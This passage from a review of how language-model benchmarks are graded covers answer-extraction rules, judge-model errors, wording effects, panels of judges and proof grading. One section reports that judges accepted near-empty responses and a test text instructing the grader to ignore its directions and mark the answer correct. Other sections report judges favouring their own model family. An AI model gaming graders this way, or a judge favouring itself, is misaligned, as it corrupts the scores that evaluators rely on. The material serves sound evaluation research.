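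The two studies also measured different things. Hua and colleagues calculated how much a model's overall score varies between prompts. Romanou and colleagues analysed the marks on individual questions, and report that changes to the questions account for about half of the variance in those marks for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Those percentages don't show a larger effect on overall scores.

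Suppose a model answers a fraction *q* of a question's versions correctly. The variance of its marks on that question is *q*(1 − *q*), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and largest if it is right half the time. Romanou and colleagues average this variance over all questions and divide by the total variance of the marks, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's overall accuracy.

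The changes can account for a large share of the variance even when a model's score stays the same. If a model answers each question correctly in exactly half of the versions, the changes account for all of the variance. But if those correct answers are spread evenly across the versions, the model scores 50% on every version.

Hua and colleagues' own data show the same pattern. People marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions under twelve templates, and only 52% of the questions received the same mark under all of them, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. The wording changed many of the model's answers to hard questions, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the total score.

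The grading method is therefore usually a bigger source of error than the choice between two clearly written prompts, at least when the model is allowed to write out its answer. Heavy typos reduce accuracy, but official benchmark prompts seldom contain them. A study of individual questions, for example to find which problems a model can solve, should use several prompts even if the grader is perfect.

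### How well rules find the letter

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), Molfese, Moroni and colleagues compared extraction methods with human readers. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions, using four prompts. One contained only the question and options, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, one required a fixed answer format, and one included five solved examples. Four people then read 1,000 of the responses and recorded which option each response gave, or that it gave no valid answer.

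The table compares a set of text-search rules with xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. Agreement scores are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, multiplied by 100. The human readers' agreement with one another averaged 98.5.

| Prompt | Rules: agreement with people | Rules: no answer found | Rules: accuracy | xFinder: agreement with people | xFinder: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
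| Question only | 90.7 | 5.5% | 57.8% | 95.8 | 59.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.3 | 8.2% | 57.6% | 89.7 | 60.3% |
| Fixed format | 97.9 | 0.6% | 57.7% | 98.4 | 58.0% |
| Five examples | 97.3 | 0.8% | 60.3% | 97.3 | 60.7% |

When the rules extracted the answers, prompts asking for reasoning scored no higher than prompts demanding a fixed format. When xFinder extracted them, the reasoning prompts scored 2.3 points higher. The rules found answers in fewer of the free-form responses, which hid the benefit of reasoning. On science and technical questions, where the rules missed 11.3% of the step-by-step responses, the benefit was 3.6 points with xFinder and 1.3 with the rules.

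Both sides are partly right, because the prompt changed both how well the models answered and how often the rules could extract an answer. A fixed format makes grading reliable but may prevent a model from working through a problem. Some responses probably lacked an answer because the researchers cut every response off at 512 tokens, which is short for step-by-step reasoning.

xFinder often reports an answer where people see none. In one response, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers classed such contradictions as invalid, but xFinder usually accepted the stated option. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses of this kind, and the larger version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them.

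xFinder also sometimes answered the question itself. When the researchers gave it deliberately ambiguous responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the larger version picked an option in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on the wording. Between 68% and 75% of its picks were correct, far more than chance. An extractor like this can give a model credit for an answer it never gave.

### Different letters from one response

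The problem is worse with reasoning models, which may discuss every option before choosing one. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested five such models and found that different extraction rules could produce different answers from the same response.

In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B ended its response with the text of the correct option inside a LaTeX box. A rule that required an exact phrase extracted nothing. A rule with a longer list of phrases extracted an option that the model had mentioned while reasoning, and a rule that extracted the last single capital letter returned the "C" from a unit of measurement. Only a rule that matched letters in brackets returned the right answer.

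On MMLU, the choice of extraction rule changed the ranking of the three Qwen3 models, which have 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. From highest to lowest score, the order was 8B, 32B, 14B with the exact-phrase rule; 14B, 32B, 8B with the longer list of phrases; and 8B, 14B, 32B with the rule for letters in brackets.

The next table shows the scores on MMLU-Pro, which is harder and has more options. The built-in rule comes from EleutherAI's evaluation library, and the last row shows the remedy Jo and colleagues propose.

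| Extraction method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase | 15.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% |
| Letter in brackets | 47.2% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Last single capital letter | 66.8% | 63.4% | 62.0% |
| Longer list of phrases | 68.4% | 65.2% | 64.2% |
| Built-in rule | 72.1% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| Asking the model again | 77.0% | 72.6% | 72.0% |

Telling the models which format to use did not solve the problem. Qwen3-32B scored only 52.6% when the prompt told it to put the letter in a marked answer field and the extraction rule matched that format. By contrast, Jo and colleagues report that small changes to the prompt, such as different option labels, made little difference to the scores. That agrees with Hua and colleagues' view of clean prompts.

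### Asking again after "Answer:"

The proposed remedy, Answer Regeneration, needs no extraction rule for multiple-choice questions. The evaluator gives the model the original question and the model's own response, adds "Answer:", and switches off the reasoning mode. The evaluator then takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Probability scoring is more suitable here than in the earlier experiments because the reasoning should already be complete and the prompt ends where an option letter would come next.

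On MMLU, the new method raised the five models' scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each. Its scores also ranked the Qwen3 models in order of size, which Jo and colleagues consider a sign of accuracy. That is weak evidence, since a grader should show when a smaller model does better. In a more direct check, people read 300 responses on which the rules and the new method disagreed, and their readings matched the regenerated answer far more often than the extracted one.

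But the model receives the question again, so it could answer a question it had failed to finish or, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge, give a different answer from the one it had stated. Their experiments with other models in the final step help show how often the method extracts an existing answer and how often it produces a new one.

Qwen3-32B's responses scored 86.9% when Google's Gemma-3-1B read them and supplied the final answer letters, and 87.1% when Qwen3-32B supplied the letters itself. A model with one billion parameters could not score close to that on its own, so Gemma must have taken nearly all its answers from Qwen3-32B's responses.

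The results differed for a weaker model, R1-Llama-8B. It scored 68.8% when it supplied the final letters itself, 67.5% when Gemma-3-1B supplied them, and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. The responses were the same, so the extra points came from Qwen3-8B, which may have been better at interpreting confused reasoning but probably also answered some questions from its own knowledge. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for the final step, which keeps another model's knowledge from affecting the score but still gives the tested model a second attempt.

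Unfinished responses are the clearest case of a second attempt. The researchers capped responses at 4,096 tokens, which cut off between 2.8% and 6.8% of them mid-reasoning. The method still picks an option for these, and a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time.

For Qwen3-32B, responses that the model had not finished explain at most 1.8 of the 5.0 points gained, because they made up 2.8% of the total and the best rule had already marked 37% of them correct. For each of the other four models, the same calculation gives a limit larger than the whole gain, so unfinished responses could account for all of it.

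Whether such answers deserve credit depends on what the exam should measure. A student who runs out of time usually gets no mark, but an evaluator may want to know what the model would have chosen if forced to stop. The two policies give different scores, so evaluators who use the method should report unfinished responses separately. They could also let the model in the final step return "no answer", as Molfese and colleagues' readers could. Hiding the question from that model would give it less chance to solve the problem again.

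### A reworded request for confidence

Wording can also affect parts of the response other than the answer, such as the stated confidence used to calculate HLE's calibration error. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested a small change to HLE's official prompt on GSM8K, which is not multiple-choice. They used the same judge as for HLE.

The original prompt asks the model to explain its final answer. The new version also asks it to explain its confidence score. The table shows each result before and after the change.

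| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% → 96.9% | 84% → 90% | 24% → 9% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% → 96.9% | 99% → 99% | 3% → 3% |
| o3-mini | 96.2% → 96.3% | 100% → 100% | 4% → 4% |
| o1 | 96.4% → 93.3% | 100% → 100% | 4% → 4% |

With the original prompt, o3 sometimes gave a confidence below 50% for problems that it almost always solved. Calibration error is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence and squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so a few very low values have a large effect. The new wording removed these low values, even though o3 still did not explain its confidence as instructed.

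Han and colleagues write that the change affected no model's accuracy, but their table shows o1 falling 3.1 points to 93.3%. On the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, that would be about 230 answers, far beyond sampling error. The 93.3% is probably a misprint. Since o1's confidence was 100%, an accuracy of 93.3% would give a calibration error of about 7%. The published error is 4%, which fits an accuracy of about 96%.

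The researchers did not report the same test on HLE, where the result might be the opposite. On that exam, o3 was right 20.3% of the time but stated an average confidence of 55%, so it was overconfident. If the new wording raised its confidence there too, its calibration error would probably increase.

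## Judges put to the test: accuracy, wording and bias

Researchers measure a judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with those of people who marked the same responses. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect to barely better than that of a grader that rejects everything, depending mainly on how hard the answers are to compare.

### Easy and hard answers to grade

Short factual answers are relatively easy for a judge model to grade. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge given the reference answer agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of responses to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of responses to questions with several correct answers.

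Reasoning problems are harder. VerifyBench, the test set on which Yan and colleagues compared judges with Math-Verify, has 1,000 questions from 41 sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. The answers are split equally among numbers, formulas, multiple-choice options and short texts. At least two people labelled each of its 2,000 responses.

GPT-4o's accuracy on these responses was 98.2% when the answer was a single option, 87.1% when it contained several numbers, and 78.1% when it was an equation. Judges often rejected a correct list because its values were in a different order, or a correct formula because it was not simplified.

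To build a harder set, Yan and colleagues collected about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models and looked for those that split five strong judges three to two. People labelled 2,000 of these, and the researchers kept 1,000, of which 709 were wrong.

| Grader | Accuracy, standard set | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
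| Llama 4 Scout | 90.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Math-Verify | 45.9% | 32.5% |
| Rejecting every response | 50.0% | 70.9% |

On the hard set, GPT-4o scored less than two points higher than a grader that rejects every response. The way the set was selected put Qwen3-32B and the two Llama models at a disadvantage, because they were among the five judges used to find the disagreements. At most three of the five could be right about any response, so the five judges' average accuracy could not exceed 60% unless they changed their verdicts when asked again. GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B were not among the five and still did poorly.

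Wrong answers make up a large share of the hard set, which Yan and colleagues attribute to larger models' tendency to accept them. It is unknown how often such borderline responses occur on a real exam, but their frequency matters more for the score than a judge's average on a balanced test set.

### A strict verifier and a lenient judge

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a separate test set, also called *VerifyBench*, of 3,989 university-level and competition problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B answered the problems, and people marked 45% of its responses correct. The researchers compared general-purpose models with trained verifiers, which are usually small models trained to grade answers.

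Two of the graders, the trained verifier xVerify-8B-I and the general model Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy, 90.1% and 91.1%, when they received the whole response and had room to reason. But xVerify accepted only 85.5% of the correct answers, while Qwen3-14B accepted 93.7%. The paper does not report what percentage of wrong answers they accepted, but the other figures imply about 5% to 6% for xVerify and 11% to 12% for Qwen3-14B. The exact rates depend on how many responses the researchers scored, which is unclear because most of the published biology percentages fit 249 questions, not the roughly 1,000 the paper describes.

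The next table shows reported accuracy, calculated as *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*), with *f* set to 5.5% for xVerify and 11.5% for Qwen3-14B. For example, at a true accuracy of 50%, the reported accuracy with xVerify would be 0.855 × 50 + 0.055 × 50 = 45.5%.

| True accuracy | Score from xVerify-8B-I | Score from Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 52.6% |
| 90% | 77.5% | 85.5% |

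Two graders with nearly equal accuracy would therefore score the same model 6 to 8 points apart. An evaluator who knew only the graders' accuracy could not predict this gap, or even whether a grader would raise or lower a score of 50%.

These error rates do not apply to HLE. GPT-4o scored 2.7% there, and a judge that accepted 11.5% of its wrong answers would have given it a higher score. The rates also vary by subject. xVerify accepted only 55.8% of correct mathematics answers, compared with 91% to 97% in the other three subjects.

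Li and colleagues suggest running a lenient judge first and then a strict verifier on the answers it accepts. This would reduce false acceptances, but a correct answer would have to pass both graders, so false rejections would rise. When they limited verdicts to eight tokens, the Qwen3 models produced no valid verdicts, presumably because they began by reasoning and ran out of tokens.

### Three judges, the same answers

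Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had three judge models grade answers from eight models to questions about a given text. People also marked 1,288 of the answers. The average correlation with the human marks was 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.65 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.22 for exact text matching.

The table shows scores on Quoref, one of the four datasets, for five of the eight models.

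| Model tested | Judge: Mistral 7B | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 73.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76.0% | 64.2% | 61.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.6% | 80.5% | 57.9% |

All three judges rank the same two models highest, but the Llama judge scores Mistral 7B 22.6 points higher than the Qwen judge does. The Llama judge places Mistral 7B above Qwen 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while the other two judges place it last of the five. All three judges scored the same answers, so the change in ranking comes from the judge. The Qwen judge seems more accurate, because across the four datasets its verdicts on Mistral 7B's answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the human marks, against 0.63 for the Llama judge.

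### Rewording the judge's instructions

An evaluator can also keep the same judge and change its prompt. Ho and colleagues tried several wordings and found that they made little difference. Their judges had reference answers, so they had less to interpret.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), the largest test of wording, ran 25 judges without reference answers on 880 items from four tasks. Each task had five versions of its instructions. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another asked whether it was "accurate". Each judge graded every item under two of the five versions.

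A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt, so the researchers repeated each prompt and subtracted this noise. If a judge agrees with itself on 99% of identical prompts and 94% of reworded ones, the rewording lowered agreement by 5 percentage points.

| Task | Items | Average agreement lost through rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 250 | 18.1 |
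| Decide whether a statement is true | 250 | 5.7 |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 130 | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 250 | 3.4 |

The averages leave out judges that often contradicted themselves on identical prompts. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, and after accounting for this, the researchers could establish a loss of more than 2 points only for the first two tasks. More than half of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, since the average loss fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to high and low. A yes-or-no verdict like the one in HLE's judge prompt should therefore be steadier than a rating.

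On the true-or-false task, Gemma 4 31B gave the same verdict under both wordings for 98.0% of statements, and Gemini 3.7 Flash for 97.6%. Magistral Small did so for only 80.4%, although it gave the same verdict 94.4% of the time when the identical prompt was repeated. Of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the steadiest overall and Llama 4 Scout the least steady. Larger judges were not consistently steadier than smaller ones from the same family. These figures measure how often individual verdicts changed, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a score.

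*JudgeSense* also shows how easily such an experiment can go wrong. The researchers withdrew an earlier version because the better answer always came first and one of the reworded instructions reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". They also retracted its conclusion, based on three models from one company, that the task matters more than the choice of judge.

The software that runs the judge can also affect its consistency. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent Claude Haiku 4.5 its prompts through an agent program, in batches of 50, its agreement with itself on identical true-or-false prompts fell from 100% to 91%.

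Even an improvement to the judge prompt can affect some models' scores more than others. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a study of tool use, judges decided whether a model had called the right software functions in the right order and with the right inputs. A program scored the same calls for comparison.

When Qwen3-32B judged the calls of Llama 3.3 70B, a structured prompt with a separate mark for each criterion raised the judge's agreement with the program by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B, the structured prompt raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Both the judge and the tested model differed between the two experiments, so the results don't show which of them caused the difference.

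Another of their experiments does isolate the tested model. The same six judges graded hard tasks without a reference, first with a prompt that set the default mark at 1 and then with one that set it at 0.5. The lower default raised the judges' agreement with the program by at most 1 point on the three strongest tested models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points on the two weakest. Under the first prompt, the judges had marked the weakest models' wrong calls too generously, which would have made those models look closer to the strong ones on a leaderboard than they were.

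### Do judges favour their own family?

Anthropic grades its models' HLE answers with Claude Opus 4.6, so it matters whether a judge favors models from its own family. Most of the evidence comes from judges that rate quality without a correct answer to compare with. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher ratings to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

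A judge may also rate its own responses highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference against a separate estimate of each response's quality, so that high ratings count as bias only when that quality doesn't justify them.

Judges have less room for favouritism on an exam with reference answers. Ho and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own answers or those of related models, and their published scores support this. Averaged over Quoref and DROP, another of their datasets, the Llama judge scored Llama models 2.8 points higher than the Qwen judge did. If both judges favoured their own families, this gap would be smaller for Qwen models, but it was larger, at 4.3 points. It was largest for Mistral's models, at about 12 points.

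This is the best available evidence for reference-based grading of short answers, but it covers only older open models and questions whose answers are mostly in the accompanying text. Two other results are less reassuring, although neither concerns exam grading:

- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. They favoured their own outputs even when they had a reference, though GPT-4o did so relatively little.
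- In *AgentJudgeBench*, GPT-5.4 appeared to overrate the order of its own tool calls by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 for other models' calls. Verma and colleagues describe this as a correlation that they could not verify further.

None of this shows whether Claude Opus 4.6 is lenient towards Claude models on HLE.

### When the judge disagrees with the answer key

A judge should follow the reference answer even if it would answer the question differently. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges do this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. Some replacements were plausible, such as another goalkeeper in a question about a goalkeeper, and others were random answers of the same type, such as any other person.

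For each question, the judge graded one response that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. It was supposed to accept the response that matched the reference it had been given. The table shows the results on SciQ, the science question set on which most judges did worst.

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
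| GPT-4o | 98.5% to 99.1% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 91.7% to 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | 99.0% to 99.2% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% to 99.4% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every response would score 50%, and GPT-4o seems to have come close to doing so with the random replacements. The researchers found that the judges' most common error was rejecting the response that matched the replacement, probably because it contradicted what they had learned in training. They could still correctly reject the true answer because it didn't match the reference.

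The failures almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, so the judges understood the task. They were less severe when the replacement was an obscure person or when the question was about a fact that changes quickly, so strong beliefs seem to cause the problem.

A stricter instruction to follow the reference recovered only part of GPT-4o's lost accuracy. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, it reduced the loss from 37.3 to 22.5 points with random replacements. Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict reduced the loss on SciQ from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible replacements but increased it from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random ones.

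The plausible replacements better represent the errors in a real exam, because an expert's mistake usually looks reasonable. HLE's judge, o3-mini, also reasons before it answers and could not solve most of the questions itself, so it should seldom strongly favor an answer that differs from the key. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not test o3-mini, and their questions were much easier than HLE's.

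A judge could also make the opposite mistake and follow the reference too rigidly. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed less with the scoring program on hard tasks when given the correct sequence of tool calls (78.9%) than when given no reference (84.6%). Verma and colleagues conclude that it penalised valid calls made in a different order. But agreement was also 78.9% when the reference came from an unrelated task. A judge that followed that reference closely should have done much worse, so the cause of the drop remains unclear.

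### Empty and formulaic responses

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave judges the reference answer and a near-empty response, such as "Thought process:" or a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The judges accepted from under 5% to over 95% of these responses, depending on the judge, the dataset and the text. Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than half of these responses in several tests.

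*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) found the same model much harder to fool. The model graded school science answers using a reference answer and a rubric, a written description of what each mark requires. When students' answers were replaced with texts such as "solution", "I don't know", or an instruction to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct, the model rejected over 90% of the replacements.

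The two studies used different questions and texts as well as different prompts, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference in results. In some of the remaining failures, the judge read the word "solution" and then supplied the missing justification from the reference answer. HLE's judge prompt may offer some protection against this, because the judge has to write down the answer it found, or "None", before giving a verdict.

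Models being tested rarely submit such texts on purpose, but they do run out of time or return nothing. If a model leaves 10% of its responses without an answer and the judge accepts a fifth of those, its score rises by 2 points. Evaluators can prevent this by having a program mark empty responses wrong before the judge sees them, and they can test the judge by sending it some blank answers.

### Would a panel of judges help?

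An evaluator could use several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, the majority accepts only 0.7%. But the judges may share some errors. If all three accept the same 3% of wrong answers and make their remaining errors independently, the majority accepts 3.1%. The panel then removes less than half of a single judge's false acceptances and costs three times as much.

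Judges do share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The judges had no reference answers, and the majority label of 100 people counted as correct. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

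effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*).

On the first of three datasets, the correlation *r* was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number to no more than 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time on this dataset, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli used the human labels to identify the best judge, and an evaluator without labels would not know which judge to trust. In the first dataset, the judges were wrong on 9% of the items on which all nine agreed.

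Newer and more accurate judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses, a task called preference judging. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, about the same as in the example of three judges who share most of their false acceptances. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of eleven that included weaker open models had more varied errors but was right only 91.5% of the time.

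In *AgentJudgeBench*, the closest test to reference-based grading, a panel of six judges with references did no better on hard tasks than the best judge alone. No comparable test exists for HLE. Its judges might share fewer errors because most verdicts are easy, or more because a badly worded reference answer can mislead them all.

Votes can still show which verdicts to check. Deng and colleagues ran one judge ten times on each student answer. When they kept only nearly unanimous verdicts, the judge's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, but the share of answers it graded fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. These figures imply that the judge had graded only about half of the dropped answers correctly, so sending those to a person would be worthwhile. But 19% of the nearly unanimous verdicts were still wrong, and repeating the same judge could not reveal which ones.

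## Mathematical proofs: grading without a short answer to match

When a judge has a short reference answer, it mostly has to decide whether the answer being graded means the same thing. For a proof, it has to grade the whole argument, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines.

Suppose an exam asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. One model writes the numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, adds them and gets 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even. Another checks 3 + 5, 7 + 9 and 11 + 13 and concludes that the pattern always holds. Both responses read smoothly and reach a true conclusion, so the judge has to notice that only the first is a proof, because the second gives examples without an argument.

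Graders often mark proofs from 0 to 7, the scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The judge may have a sample solution or a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn marks. A valid proof can take a route that neither includes, so neither works like an ordinary answer key.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with four attempts per problem. Two people with experience of olympiad-level contests marked each proof independently, using a scheme the team had written. Three models then marked the same proofs using the scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked proof.

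The table shows average totals out of 42 for six of the models, and the average over all eleven.

| Model tested | People | Judge: Claude 3.7 | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
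| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

On average, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave about four times as many marks as human graders did. The largest overestimate was by a factor of 22, when o3-mini graded its own proofs. The models being graded almost always presented their attempts as solutions, so failed attempts looked like finished proofs, and the judges often gave marks for unjustified steps. The judges also ranked the models in the wrong order. For example, o3-mini ranked QwQ first and the human graders' top model ninth.

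o4-mini came closer to the human marks, but it added 8.5 marks on average to the four OpenAI models and only 2.8 to the other seven. Petrov and colleagues found this preference for OpenAI's proofs statistically significant. The other two judges showed little or none of it, so the proofs probably weren't just more persuasive to any reader.

### Google DeepMind's grader

Later that year, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reported much better agreement between human and automatic grading. Its benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Experts and an automatic grader both marked proofs from 14 models. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a sample solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Across the 14 models, the average human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.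 Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

The results for single proofs were far worse. In a companion test, IMO-GradingBench, models classified 1,000 proofs as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best judge, o3, agreed with the experts on 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 44.3%. The classes were about equally common, so guessing would have been right about 25% of the time. Gemini's difficulty was in judging arguments, because it agreed with people on 98.9% of 800 responses with short answers.

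Part of the gap arises because the judges on IMO-GradingBench saw only the problem and the proof, without a sample solution or guidelines. The rest comes from averaging, which Luong and colleagues say smooths out errors on individual proofs. They recommend that people still check individual marks.

### How averaging hides errors

Suppose a judge's mark for a single proof typically differs from the human mark by 2 out of 7, which is realistic given that o3's average error on IMO-GradingBench was about 1.4 marks. If the errors are independent and as often too high as too low, the typical error in a model's average over 30 problems falls to 2/√30, or about 0.37 marks, which is 5 percentage points.

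The correlation also depends on how much the tested models differ. If σ is the standard deviation of their true averages and *e* is the typical error in an average, then

correlation = σ / √(σ² + *e*²).

On the advanced problems, the 14 models' average scores from human graders had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so this rather poor judge would reach a correlation of 0.96. Much of that spread comes from Google's Gemini Deep Think, which scored 65.7%, while the next best model scored 37.6%. Without it, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the same judge's correlation would drop to 0.89. Even a poor judge can therefore reach a high correlation when the models' scores are far apart.

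Correlation is also unaffected by overall leniency, so a judge that gave every model 10 points more than human graders did would still correlate perfectly with them. Averaging removes errors that vary at random from proof to proof, but not a judge's preference for one model's way of writing. The judges' USAMO totals are averages too, yet their correlations with the human totals, calculated from the published figures, are only about 0.65 for o4-mini, 0.3 for Claude 3.7 and 0.2 for o3-mini.

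Researchers who rely on an automatic grader can check it by having people mark some of the results. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used automatic marks for most of its IMO-ProofBench scores. Experts who didn't know those marks also graded one full run for each of two Gemini models, and their scores were close to the automatic ones.

### Pass or fail

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested newer judges on the IMO-GradingBench proofs and gave the judges a sample solution. A proof passed if it earned 6 or 7 marks. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass or fail decision 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time.

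These figures are not directly comparable with o3's 54.0%, because choosing between two classes with a sample solution is an easier task. When Grayzel compared the marks themselves, Opus 4.7's marks on single proofs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with people's marks, much lower than the figures of more than 0.9 for model averages.

Three cheaper open models graded all 1,000 proofs. Human graders had passed 34.1% of them. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error figures.

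| Grader | Agreement with people | Passing proofs accepted | Failing proofs accepted | Pass rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81.2% | 9.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 88.9% | 18.2% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.1% | 95.3% | 27.7% | 50.8% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 91.2% | 16.2% | 41.8% |
| All three must pass it | 87.9% | 77.7% | 6.8% | 31.0% |

Every row uses the same proofs, so the choice of judge alone moved the pass rate from 34% to 51%. DeepSeek's pass rate matches the human one almost exactly, but only because it wrongly rejected about 64 proofs and wrongly accepted about 63.

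Judge models were also often lenient on university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that 48 experts and seven judge models gave to more than 1,300 proofs by five models. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient, but its average marks were still up to 0.18 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1.

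Some of the disagreement may come from the human marks, since a judge model can't agree with people much more often than they agree with one another. When several experts graded the same research-level solutions for *IMProofBench* (2025), pairs of them agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic.

### Rewording the instructions for a proof judge

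Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave six models three judging prompts: one with little guidance, one with a general 7-mark rubric, and one that required a strict check of every step. The strict prompt lowered accuracy the most, by about 27 points for GPT-5.2, because it led the judges to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a judge checking line by line can miss how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent gap.

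Smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often. Some repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and others supplied a missing argument themselves without counting the gap as an error. One of the team's prompts uses this tendency to fill gaps by instructing the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Combining the verdicts from several specialized prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%.

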